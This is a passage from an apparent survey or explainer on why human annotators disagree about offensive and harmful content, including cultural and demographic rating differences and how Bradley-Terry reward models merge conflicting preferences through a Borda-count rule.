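| Too little context | 4 |

The researchers found subjective elements in 46 of the 60 comments. In one, the writer called another user's edits "ridiculous", and readers could reasonably disagree about whether that insulted the user. But the researchers thought 11 comments had a clear answer, so some annotators had made a mistake. Most annotators were wrong about the four that were clearly not offensive.

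This is good evidence that most of these splits were not caused by carelessness, though the exact numbers depend on the researchers' judgement of what is open to opinion. Nobody asked the students to explain their answers. The analysis also covers only comments narrowly voted "offensive", and those that narrowly missed the label may differ.

When the researchers merged the answers into one label per comment, they discarded some contested comments, including those with two votes for "offensive" and three against. Alpha for the remaining data was 0.64. A higher alpha can therefore result from removing difficult comments rather than from greater agreement among annotators.

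Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, had earlier found similar causes among American crowd workers. Five people labelled each of 10,753 tweets from 2020 about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. The researchers removed workers who did badly on test tweets, but the labels still split three to two on 28% of the tweets. People would probably disagree less about ordinary tweets, because the researchers deliberately included many on which a group of automated classifiers disagreed.

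Many of the contested tweets referred to earlier messages that the workers couldn't see. Others expressed anger at nobody in particular, or asked rhetorical questions, such as whether the police would have been as violent if George Floyd had been white. Showing workers the earlier messages might settle some of the disagreements about tweets that referred to them, but it would do little for the rhetorical questions, where Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that workers' political opinions affected their labels.

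### Predicting disagreement from the text

If a program could predict which comments will divide people, a developer could send those to more annotators and save money on the rest. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, trained models to estimate from a comment's text alone how widely its ratings would vary, using three sets of ratings for offensive language, hate speech and toxicity. The correlation between the estimated and actual variance was between about 0.3 and 0.45, depending mainly on the dataset. The text evidently contains some information about disagreement, but the models left most of the differences between comments unexplained.

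A wide spread of ratings doesn't necessarily mean that people hold opposite views, so the researchers also defined an *opposition index*:

index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of annotators who gave low, middle and high ratings. "Min" means the smaller of the two shares in brackets. If half of the ratings are low and half are high, the index is 1. If 40% are low, 20% are in the middle and 40% are high, it is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64. If all the ratings are in the middle, it is 0.

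The models could distinguish comments with no opposition from those with some, but their predictions for the most divisive comments were far too low. When the true index was close to 1, they typically predicted about 0.4, which is the index for a split of 80% to 20%. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that there were too few such comments to learn from, that a few careless answers can make a comment look more divisive than it is, and that some opposition comes from annotators' beliefs and experiences, which aren't in the text.

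Disagreement may be more predictable from text than these results show. The researchers used a small language model to represent the comments, and a larger one might capture more. The variance they were predicting was also unreliable, because most comments had only four or five ratings, so it depended heavily on who happened to give them. Even a perfect prediction of how the whole population would disagree wouldn't match the measured variance exactly. The correlations were highest for the hate speech data, which had about 11 ratings per comment, although the datasets differed in other ways too.

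Another approach is to train several classifiers and see where they disagree. Leonardelli and colleagues trained five, and the classifiers' agreement had a correlation of 0.51 with the crowd workers' agreement. A single classifier's confidence is less helpful. In *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the majority labels for the same tweets, and it sorted even the most contested tweets into groups with nearly uniform predictions.

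### Separating error, ambiguity and division

A split vote can have three quite different causes. Somebody may have made an error. The comment may be ambiguous, so that people read it in different ways. Or people may read it in the same way and be divided over whether it is offensive. A developer should correct errors, add context to ambiguous comments, and decide whose view to follow when people are divided. No single test identifies the cause, but three tests together can narrow it down:

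| Cause | Ask the same person again | Ask more people | Compare groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The answer often changes | One answer usually pulls clearly ahead | Little difference within and between groups |
| Ambiguity | The answer may change | The split remains | Usually little difference within and between groups |
| Division between people | The answer usually stays the same | The split remains | More agreement within groups than between them, if the groups match the division |

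Asking the same person the same question again is the best test for careless errors. If random slips were the only cause of disagreement, people would contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. If annotators instead repeated their own answers 95% of the time but matched another person's only 70% of the time, slips would explain little of the disagreement. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends such checks because people can be consistent about a subjective question without agreeing with each other. The paper reports no known earlier use of these checks in hate speech projects.

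Having people rate the same items twice can help separate disagreement due to personal taste from inconsistency in each person's answers. In a follow-up study, Brielmann and Pelli had 59 people rate the beauty of photographs twice. They estimated that 19% of the variation in ratings came from shared taste, 58% from personal taste, and 23% from differences that didn't repeat across the two ratings. People gave both ratings in one session, so some may have remembered their first answers, which would make personal taste look more stable than it is.

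Leder and colleagues had people rate the same items twice, a week apart. Among people who rated by their own taste, personal taste made up 74% of the taste-related variation for abstract paintings but only 36% for faces. These figures leave out the tendency of some people to give higher ratings to everything, which could be a habit in using the scale or a real difference in how much they like things. Including it raises the figures to 79% and 44%. Similarly, an annotator who gives generally severe offensiveness ratings may use the scale differently or may find comments more offensive. The percentages don't measure disagreement about offensive comments, which people may judge more uniformly than abstract art.

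Asking annotators the same question twice doesn't identify every cause of disagreement. An annotator who has misunderstood the instructions will make the same mistake both times. One who always reads "Nice work" as sarcastic will also answer consistently, even though the disagreement comes from the comment's ambiguity. To test for ambiguity, a developer could give annotators more context, such as telling them that the two people in a conversation are old friends. If most of the disagreement disappears, the missing context was probably the cause.

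Small panels often overstate or understate disagreement, so it helps to use more annotators. If 80% of a population finds a comment offensive, there is a 26% chance that at most three out of five annotators will say so. With 25 annotators, the chance of a share that low (at most 15) is about 2%. If the population is evenly divided, five annotators will split four to one or agree completely 38% of the time. A larger panel gives a better estimate of how many people hold each view, but it can't show whether a stable split comes from different readings of the comment or from different standards.

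Comparing agreement within and between groups can provide evidence that annotators are divided along group lines. *GRASP* (2023) measures how much a group's members agree with each other and how much they agree with everyone else. Both figures are high when people mostly agree about the task, and low when they find it hard to agree whatever their group. The method divides agreement within the group by agreement with outsiders, and a result well above 1 suggests that the group's members share a distinct view. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) applies this measure to safety ratings.

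Chance can also make groups, especially small ones, look different. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) checks for this by randomly regrouping annotators from different countries 100,000 times. Agreement between the actual countries was 2.62 standard deviations lower than the average between random groups, which would be unlikely if nationality made no difference.

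Both methods can only test groups that the researchers thought to record. In the example of the 200 annotators, comparing men and women would find nothing if both camps contained the same proportion of each. But if all the annotators have judged many of the same comments, researchers can look for camps by comparing people's answers directly. In the example, each person's ranking would match those of their own camp perfectly and be the exact reverse of the other camp's. Brielmann and Pelli calculated the correlations between people's responses to their photographs and found no sign of two camps. Most people's average correlation with the others was between 0.2 and 0.5, as one would expect if people's tastes are partly shared and partly individual.

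## Do groups differ in what offends them or in how they use the scale?

Suppose two groups of annotators judge three comments. A is "Nobody asked you", B is the "genius" comment, and C is "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote". Most members of each group answer like this:

| | A | B | C | Order, most offensive first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Not offensive | Not offensive | Offensive | C, B, A |
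| Group 2 | Not offensive | Offensive | Offensive | C, B, A |

The two groups label B differently. Comparisons don't detect this, because both groups rank the comments in the same order and comparisons don't measure where "offensive" begins. Whether missing this difference matters depends on why the groups differ.

The groups may label B differently because of response style, a habit of using a scale or label in a certain way regardless of the item. Group 2 may call anything impolite "offensive" while Group 1 keeps the word for serious attacks, even though B would bother neither group much. In that case the groups don't really disagree about B, and a developer is better off using comparisons, which ignore the difference in labels. But Group 2 may really tolerate less. Its members may feel hurt by B, stop posting, or want moderators to remove it. A platform that collected only comparisons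 would then miss this difference in tolerance, which is what it most needs to know.

### Looking for a habit

Labels for three comments can't separate these explanations, but answers to a second question on the same scale can help, because a group's habit of using the scale in a certain way should affect both sets of answers. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) collected suitable data for another purpose in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*. They recruited 630 annotators in 30 groups balanced by age, gender and ethnicity to judge about 1,000 AI-generated images. Annotators rated from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image themselves and how harmful other people would find it.

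| Annotators | Average, "to you" | Average, "to others" |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| *Difference* | *0.23* | *0.09* |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| *Difference* | *0.43* | *0.20* |

The differences between groups are less than half as large in the last column, for the question about what upsets others. They should be about the same for both questions if women and Black annotators simply tended to choose higher numbers, so much of the difference seems to lie in what people found harmful themselves. What remains could come from how the groups use the scale or from different ideas about what upsets others. The group differences are small compared with those between individuals. The probability that a woman's rating was higher than a man's was only about 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

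A developer could also ask annotators about consequences, such as whether the platform should remove the comment or whether they would leave the discussion. People's answering habits can affect these responses too, but the responses concern something the platform can act on.

The order in which each group ranks the comments is stronger evidence of a difference in what offends them. A habit of giving high ratings can raise all of a group's scores, but it can't make one group consider comment B worse than comment C while the other considers C worse. Pairwise comparisons can therefore reveal that groups object to different things, but not that one group objects more to everything.

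### Ratings from 21 countries

*D3CODE* (2024) is a dataset of offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. Each person rated 40 items on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Five of these were plainly harmless and included to catch careless annotators. The researchers chose half of the dataset's 4,554 comments because earlier annotators seemed likely to have disagreed about them, so it has a higher share of contested comments than an ordinary website. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) analysed the ratings together with the raters' answers to a questionnaire about moral values.

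On a five-point scale from 0 to 4, the regional averages were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13). They were lowest in Oceania and in a region made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The overall differences remained when the researchers accounted for age, gender or socio-economic status.

With about 150,000 ratings, though, even small differences are statistically significant. The largest gap between regions was 0.39 points, a tenth of the scale, while ratings within a region typically varied by well over a point. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region, so where an annotator lives is a weak predictor of how they will rate a comment.

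Regional averages can also hide differences between countries. The average in China was below 0.6, lower than anywhere else. Davani and colleagues suggest this could reflect Chinese norms or just the people they recruited, two thirds of whom were between 30 and 50. The regional differences remained when they left China out.

Everyone in the study read the comments in English and said they were fluent. Companies often annotate English text this way, but in many countries fluent English speakers are an unusual group, so their answers may not represent those of other people in their country.

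Half of the study's participants saw a note that defined extremely offensive language as, roughly, vulgar or hurtful words meant to insult a person or group. If regions differed only because people understood the scale differently, this shared definition should have reduced the gap between regions. The gap shrank slightly. The F statistic, which compares variation between regions with variation within them, was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it. The researchers don't report whether that drop is larger than chance would produce. The note also defined only the top of the scale, so people could still disagree about where mild offence begins.

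### Do moral values explain the differences?

The questionnaire gave each person a score from 1 to 5 on each of six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Care and purity explained part of the difference between regions. People who scored a point higher on care than their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the figure was 0.05.

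Davani and colleagues conclude that individual moral values matter more than the norms of a person's country. Their evidence is weaker than it looks. A country's average care score had an estimated effect of 0.27, nearly twice that of an individual's difference from the average. The country effect wasn't statistically significant, but with only 21 countries, the study could easily have missed a real effect. The 39.5% better supports the idea that individual differences matter, though it doesn't show that those differences are moral.

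Response style could also produce a link between moral values and offensiveness ratings. People answered the moral questionnaire on a scale too, so anyone who tends to choose high numbers would score high on care and also rate comments as more offensive. But this habit should have affected all six moral concerns, and only care and purity explained a significant part of the regional differences, so response style is probably not the whole explanation.

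### Culture in other safety datasets

In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) looked for safety datasets that recorded where annotators came from as well as their demographics. They found only eight, including D3CODE, among 1,062 candidates. They then grouped countries using the World Values Survey, which places each country on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which stress security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal freedom.

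Their model of a rating has four parts:

rating = overall average + annotator's tendency + item's tendency + random error

An annotator's tendency is how much higher or lower than average they rate items in general. The researchers first predicted ratings from age, gender and, where available, ethnicity, and then added the annotator's cultural zone. This addition significantly improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets.

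Adding culture usually brought a modest improvement, reducing the unexplained variation in annotators' tendencies by an average of 4.6%, and by 4.8% in D3CODE. The largest reduction, 18.5%, came from a dataset of AI-generated images. People from different cultures rated different images in that dataset, so their ratings may have differed because the images did. Without it, the average falls to about 2.7%.

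This analysis can't separate tolerance from response style either, since both affect an annotator's tendency.

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many items a culturally narrow group of annotators would wrongly pass as safe. They divided countries into four quadrants by which side of each axis they fall on, and looked for items that exactly one quadrant would consider unsafe. In one case, a commenter expressed disgust at how long the Roman Catholic Church would take to "wise up". None of the eight annotators from secular, self-expression countries marked the comment offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expression countries did.

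By this method, about 10% of items in most of the datasets were culturally sensitive. That figure depends heavily on how sure one wants to be. For each quadrant, the researchers estimated H, the probability that a majority of people there would call the item unsafe. With two quadrants, the score for an item that only the first considers unsafe is:

S = H_1 × (1 − H_2)

An item counts as sensitive if S is above 0.5. Suppose two of three annotators in the first quadrant call it unsafe, and none of three in the second does. H is then 0.69 for the first and 0.06 for the second, so S is 0.69 × 0.94 = 0.65, and the item counts. Chance often produces such a split. If 20% of people in both quadrants would call an item unsafe, a panel of three from each would still make it count as sensitive about 11% of the time. This is less likely with larger panels, which many items had, but some of the 10% must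 still be due to chance. When the researchers required S to exceed 0.7, the share fell to about 3%.

In nearly all the datasets with rating scales, the method also treats any rating above 0 as "unsafe", so a 1 for slight impoliteness counts the same as a 4. A group that avoids 0 out of habit would therefore seem to find many items unsafe that others accept.

But if groups differed only in how they use the scale, the same group should nearly always be the only one to rate an item unsafe. In D3CODE, 289 items seemed unsafe only to the traditional, survival quadrant, but 126 seemed unsafe only to the secular, self-expression quadrant, which is its opposite on both axes. Some of these reversals could be due to chance, but others probably reflect topics that bother one group and not the other.

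### Safe but inappropriate

Groups may also seem to disagree because one is judging safety and another cultural appropriateness. *Pluralis*, the benchmark of questions paired with pictures, avoids this by asking about the two separately. Suggesting a clock as a gift is safe everywhere but inappropriate in Chinese-speaking cultures. Advising someone to pack an e-cigarette for a trip is unremarkable in many countries but a safety problem in Singapore, where importing them is illegal.

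The benchmark contains 6,448 prompts in eight languages from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Parrish and colleagues tested three AI models in 14 combinations of place and language, and all three did worse on appropriateness than on safety in every combination. On English prompts from Pakistan, one model had a violation score of 0 for safety but 0.41 for appropriateness, so a developer who asked only about safety would have seen no problem.

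The scores are rough, since a panel of AI judges produced them. For models that seldom gave bad replies, the judges missed 61% to 68% of the violations that people had found. *Pluralis* also can't show whether, say, Koreans are easier to offend than Pakistanis, because local teams wrote the prompts for their own countries and fewer than 1% of the pairs of text and picture appear in more than one place.

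Agreement among the human annotators varied widely from place to place. Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In Korea, it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones. Different people judged the two sets, so the language may not be the cause of the difference.

High agreement within a country may also depend on which groups are missing from the sample. The annotators in Singapore worked in Malay or Tamil, and Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that they had no Chinese group. Chinese Singaporeans are the country's largest ethnic group and the one most likely to object to a clock as a gift.

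### Correcting for strict and lenient annotators

The model that Kennedy and colleagues used to separate how hateful a comment is from how strict its annotators are can also correct the ratings. In plain notation, it is:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P(k) is the chance that the annotator gives rating k, and P(k − 1) is the chance of the rating just below it. The other symbols have these meanings:

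- θ is how hateful the comment is.
- δ is how hard it is to get a high rating on this particular question. For example, more comments count as disrespectful than as calls for genocide.
- α is the annotator's severity. As in a strict examiner's marking, a higher α makes high ratings less likely.
- τ_k is how hard it is to get from rating k − 1 to rating k.

This model can reproduce the two groups described at the start of the section. Suppose annotators answer a single yes-or-no question with δ and τ both 0, and α is 2 for members of Group 1 and 0 for members of Group 2.

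| Comment | θ | Group 1 answering "offensive" | Group 2 answering "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 5% | 27% |
| B | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| C | 3 | 73% | 95% |

For B, θ − α is −1 in Group 1 and 1 in Group 2, so a member of Group 1 has a 27% chance of calling it offensive and a member of Group 2 has a 73% chance. C is the only comment that most of Group 1 calls offensive, whereas most of Group 2 calls B offensive too, although each comment has the same θ for everyone. A developer who trains a classifier on θ therefore removes this difference between the groups.

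This has the same drawback as using comparisons. If Group 2 really tolerates less, the correction removes an important difference between the groups. But the model also estimates α for every annotator, so the developer can still see how much the groups differ, which comparisons don't show. Neither method shows why the groups differ.

The correction only works if different annotators rate some of the same comments. If Group 1 had seen only mild comments and Group 2 only vicious ones, nobody could tell whether Group 2's ratings were higher because of the annotators or the comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore used shared reference comments and placed each of the remaining comments in four different batches.

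The model also assumes that an annotator's strictness is the same for every comment and question, but someone who mainly minds insults to religion would be stricter about those. The researchers also removed annotators whose answers seemed poor, judging this partly by how well they fitted the model. This helps filter out random clicking, but it could also remove people whose strong views on one topic make them look inconsistent.

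### Does a higher score mean something worse?

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) measures *responsiveness*, which is how closely a group's scores follow the severity of the items, without putting everyone on a common scale. Since nobody can observe true severity, the method needs a reference that sorts items into safe and unsafe. This reference can come from experts applying written guidelines or from the other annotators' ratings.

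Two measures then compare the group's scores with the reference. The first is the share of items labelled unsafe in the reference, calculated separately for each score the group gave. This share should rise with every step of the scale. The second is whether the group generally gives higher scores to unsafe items than to safe ones.

Suppose experts consider 10% of the images a group scored 0 to be unsafe, 30% of those it scored 1, 2 or 3, and 80% of those it scored 4. The group evidently separates the worst images from the rest. But by the experts' standard, an image it scored 3 is no more likely to be unsafe than one it scored 1, so a developer shouldn't treat the difference between those scores as information about severity.

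*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* applies these measures to ratings of AI-generated images. With experts as the reference, the share of unsafe images rose least steadily from one score to the next for Latin American and East Asian groups. For East Asian annotators, it didn't rise consistently between scores of 1 and 3. These groups still separated safe from unsafe images about as well as others did. With the other annotators as the reference, Black groups were lowest on both measures.

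A low result therefore means that a group's scores don't follow that reference. It doesn't show that the group uses the scale badly. The paper suggests that a crowd's judgement may miss harms that historically marginalised people notice, and it warns against using the measures to exclude anyone. It recommends looking at the items behind a mismatch, since they may show that the group has a distinct view of what is harmful.

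The method assumes that people are no less likely to give an item a high score if they perceive it as worse. This is a weaker assumption than Kennedy and colleagues make, because each person may perceive severity differently. But the method doesn't correct any ratings. It also can't show whether Group 1 or Group 2 tolerates less, because both give higher ratings to worse comments and so could both do well on it.

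### Disagreement inside a community

All of these studies sort people into groups before comparing them. Many researchers also look for annotators who belong to the group that a comment targets, because they reasonably assume that these annotators understand it better. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested whether such annotators agree with each other. They studied three slurs that target Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women. Some of the people each slur targets have *reclaimed* it, or adopted it for use among themselves, often as a sign of pride or friendship.

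Each of the 21 annotators, recruited through networks for people in AI research, belonged to a community that had reclaimed the slur they judged. The study used 100 posts for each slur. Annotators said whether the slur was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech. They answered the reporting question twice, imagining first that the author belonged to the community and then that the author didn't.

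Agreement was low on every question. The highest alpha was 0.33, for whether the slur against women was derogatory. Alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs when the question was whether to report a post by a member of the community.

Raters agreed slightly less than expected by chance (alpha = −0.06) on whether to report posts in which an outsider used the slur against Black people. That figure may exaggerate the disagreement, because alpha can be low even when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

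The annotators' answers clearly depended on who they imagined had written the post. Chance and colleagues compared the share of annotators who would report each post with the score it received from Perspective API, an automated tool for detecting abusive language. For the slur against Black people, the average difference was 0.42 when annotators imagined a Black author and 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. The tool gave each post only one score, so the change from 0.42 to 0.14 must have come from the annotators' answers.

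Some of the disagreement came from missing context. One post used the slur to refer to women and said they wanted a "lemonade moment". One annotator took this as a reference to Beyoncé, who released an album called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense. Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that personal history mattered too.

This was a small study of people with an unusual professional background, and the researchers don't claim that it represents the three communities. It still shows that belonging to the same community doesn't guarantee agreement. Recruiting annotators from the targeted group can add knowledge that others lack, but a majority vote among them will still discard some members' views.

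Narrower categories can reveal a shared view that broader ones mostly miss. Rastogi and colleagues used the GRASP measure, on which a result well above 1 suggests a shared view. The result was about 1.1 for Black annotators as a whole and 1.04 for Generation Z annotators, but 1.38 for Black Generation Z annotators. However, each further division leaves fewer people in every group, which limits how narrow the categories can be in practice.

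### How much do personal traits explain?

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) tests how well detailed information about people accounts for their ratings. In the study, 100 Americans rated 150 requests that someone might make to an AI assistant, from 0 (completely harmless) to 100 (the greatest possible harm). The researchers used a language model to write harmless, borderline and harmful versions of thousands of requests, then selected mostly borderline ones. Everyone rated every request, so differences between people can't come from seeing different items.

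Annotators also answered questions about their age, gender, education, politics, experience of online abuse, moral values, empathy and several other traits. They gave higher ratings if they had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more often, and lower ratings if they were male, liberal or more educated. But all these traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the model also included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27%.

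This comparison somewhat understates the importance of personal traits. The researchers deliberately included both harmless and harmful requests, so much of the variation was bound to come from the requests. Traits also had small effects on which kinds of harm people took most seriously. Still, knowing all these traits would only slightly improve a developer's predictions of an annotator's ratings.

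*PluriHarms* gave an example at each end of its scale to limit differences in how people used it. Asking about today's weather in Seattle was a 0, and asking how to traffic children across borders was a 100. Examples like these give people the same end points, but each person still has to decide what a 30 or a 70 means.

In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that ratings of one request, for help with secretly favouring job applicants from prestigious universities, ranged from 0 to 100 and averaged 51.16. Taken literally, the ratings mean that at least one person thought the request as harmless as asking about the weather and at least one thought it as bad as child trafficking, and the average describes neither view.

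Two people who feel the same about a request might rate it 40 and 60 because they use the middle of the scale differently, but that can't easily explain a 0 and a 100. However, some people choose extreme numbers for almost everything, and two such people out of 100 would be enough to make the ratings cover the whole range. Everyone rated all 150 requests, so a researcher can check whether the people who gave this one a 0 or a 100 did the same throughout or only for a few requests they felt strongly about.

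## What does a reward model learn from people who disagree?

Reward models are seldom trained on data as complete as those of *PluriHarms*, where everyone judged every request. Typically, only one person compares each pair of replies, and the data don't record who that person was. The reward model must still learn to give each reply a single score.

### How comparisons train a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model adapted to produce a number instead of text. It reads a prompt x and a reply y and gives a score r(x, y). For each comparison in the training data, the developer calculates a *loss*, which measures how badly the scores fit the annotator's choice:

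loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen reply) − r(x, rejected reply))

Here σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), so σ of the difference is the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator would make this choice. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss.

| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 |

The loss therefore falls as the chosen reply's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Widening a gap that is already large lowers the loss only slightly, while a large gap in the wrong direction makes it much higher. If 60% of answers favour one reply and 40% favour the other, the average loss is lowest when the first reply scores ln(60/40), or about 0.41, above the second, because the model then predicts the same 60/40 split.

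*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward-model training with ranking chatbots on a public leaderboard. The leaderboard's 130 models took part in over 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each. In reward-model training, a reply typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model can still score that reply, as well as replies nobody has compared, because it learns which features of a text are associated with being chosen.

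Sun and colleagues also give one set of assumptions that justifies the formula. They assume that each reply has one true value and that each annotator perceives that value plus a random personal bias. Under these assumptions, disagreement is noise around the true value. If people disagree because they care about different things, there is no single true value for the score to estimate.

### A 60/40 split can hide two camps

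Suppose 60% of annotators choose a reply with a sarcastic joke over a plain reply. Everybody might be unsure, with each person picking the joke 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always pick the joke and the other 40% always pick the plain reply. If every answer comes from a different, unnamed person, each answer has a 60% chance of favouring the joke in either case. Collecting more answers therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and the reward model learns the same difference of 0.41 between the replies' rewards.

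The developer could tell the two cases apart by asking each person twice, since only people in firm camps would always repeat their answers. But the developer would have to record which answers came from the same person.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) considers another possibility, that some people see no difference between the options and choose only because the format makes them. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Chidambaram and colleagues showing that two-way comparisons alone are sometimes not enough to distinguish groups with different preferences. Richer answers, such as one person's ranking of three replies, can provide the missing information.

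Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but isn't given to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and the question the annotator answered, as when Anthropic combined comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harm.

### Training follows the Borda count

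Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training merges these hidden differences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to appear, that data are unlimited, and that the model can give any reply any score.

Suppose 60% of people rank three replies A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone answers according to their ranking:

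| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The reward model ranks B first, although 60% of people prefer A to B. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, so the model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A.

This happens because the best fit has to match each reply's total wins, and B has more than A.

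B may be a reasonable choice, since everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of people rank A last. But developers who train a reward model in the usual way have adopted this voting rule, perhaps without knowing it, and the winner depends on things that seem irrelevant. Without C, A would have won. A also overtakes B if the pair A and B appears in the data more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

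Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who like A best falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win. A would still win if only slightly more than a third of them did this. An ordinary crowd worker probably couldn't plan this, since it requires knowing which replies are close rivals, but an organised group might.

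*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that the Borda count also governs direct preference optimization, a common method that trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### When the Bradley-Terry assumption fails

No set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the answers about A, B and C exactly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training then finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the true choice probabilities. For a pair where a share p of people choose the first reply and the model predicts q, the distance is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

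p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Training minimises the average of this distance over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair appears. Adding more comparisons of A and B can therefore change the winner, because errors on that pair then count for more.

More data of the same kind doesn't remove the remaining error. In a simulation that satisfied the Bradley-Terry assumption, the average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 with 131,072. When the researchers altered the probabilities so that no scores could fit them, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points. The scores approached the same best fit in both cases.

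Pukdee and colleagues also say that the assumption is guaranteed to hold when the chosen and rejected replies to any given prompt are statistically independent, as when one program writes good replies and another separately writes bad ones. If someone instead produced the better reply by editing the worse one, the two are strongly dependent, so the model may fit the data poorly.

But a good fit doesn't show that people agree. With only two replies, Bradley-Terry scores can match any split that isn't unanimous, including the 60/40 split between two groups with firm, opposing preferences.

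A reward model's accuracy also depends on which comparisons its training data cover. The researchers trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them on general requests, using another reward model's preferences as the correct answers. Training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harm data gave 74.0% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for data from the same source as the test. The Anthropic data covered fewer of the differences that mattered in the test. A developer who collects comparisons mostly about offensive replies may therefore get a reward model that is less reliable on other requests.

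### Votes don't show how much people care

Suppose 60 people mildly like the sarcastic joke, and it improves the reply by 1 point for each of them. Another 40 are badly hurt by it, and for them it makes the reply 5 points worse. If everyone picks the reply they prefer, the joke wins by 60 votes to 40. Its average effect is:

(60 × 1 − 40 × 5) / 100 = −1.4

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from anonymous comparisons alone. Their proof uses two populations, each of which compares an option worth 0 to everyone with a second option:

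| | Value to one half | Value to the other half | Average | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

The second option is better on average in the first population and worse in the second population, but both populations produce identical comparisons. Any method that learns only from these comparisons must give the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong about at least one.

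In some cases, standard training does rank replies by people's average opinion of them, such as when opinions vary around the average in the same way for every reply. This condition is likely to fail for offensive content, because opinions of a risky joke probably vary much more than opinions of a plain answer.

Ratings would add the missing information if people could report their feelings on a common scale. Sixty ratings of 1 and forty of −5 average −1.4, and a model trained to minimise squared error would learn that average. The usual objection is that one person's −5 may not mean the same as another's. If the 40 people who are hurt avoid the ends of the scale and answer −1, the average becomes 0.2, which again favours the joke. People could also exaggerate their ratings to gain influence.

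Averaging ratings avoids the assumption in comparisons that every preference is equally strong, but it assumes instead that each number means the same thing to everyone. Even accurate measurements of how strongly people feel wouldn't settle what to do, because catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn.

### How far can the result fall below the best average?

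Comparisons contain some information about intensity if people answer less consistently when they care less. Suppose each person in the joke example chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with their own gain or loss as the difference in scores. Those who gain 1 point pick the joke 73% of the time, and those who lose 5 points pick it less than 1% of the time. The joke then gets only 44% of the votes and loses. But the vote share barely changes once a loss is large. If the second group lost 50 points instead of 5, the joke would still get 44%.

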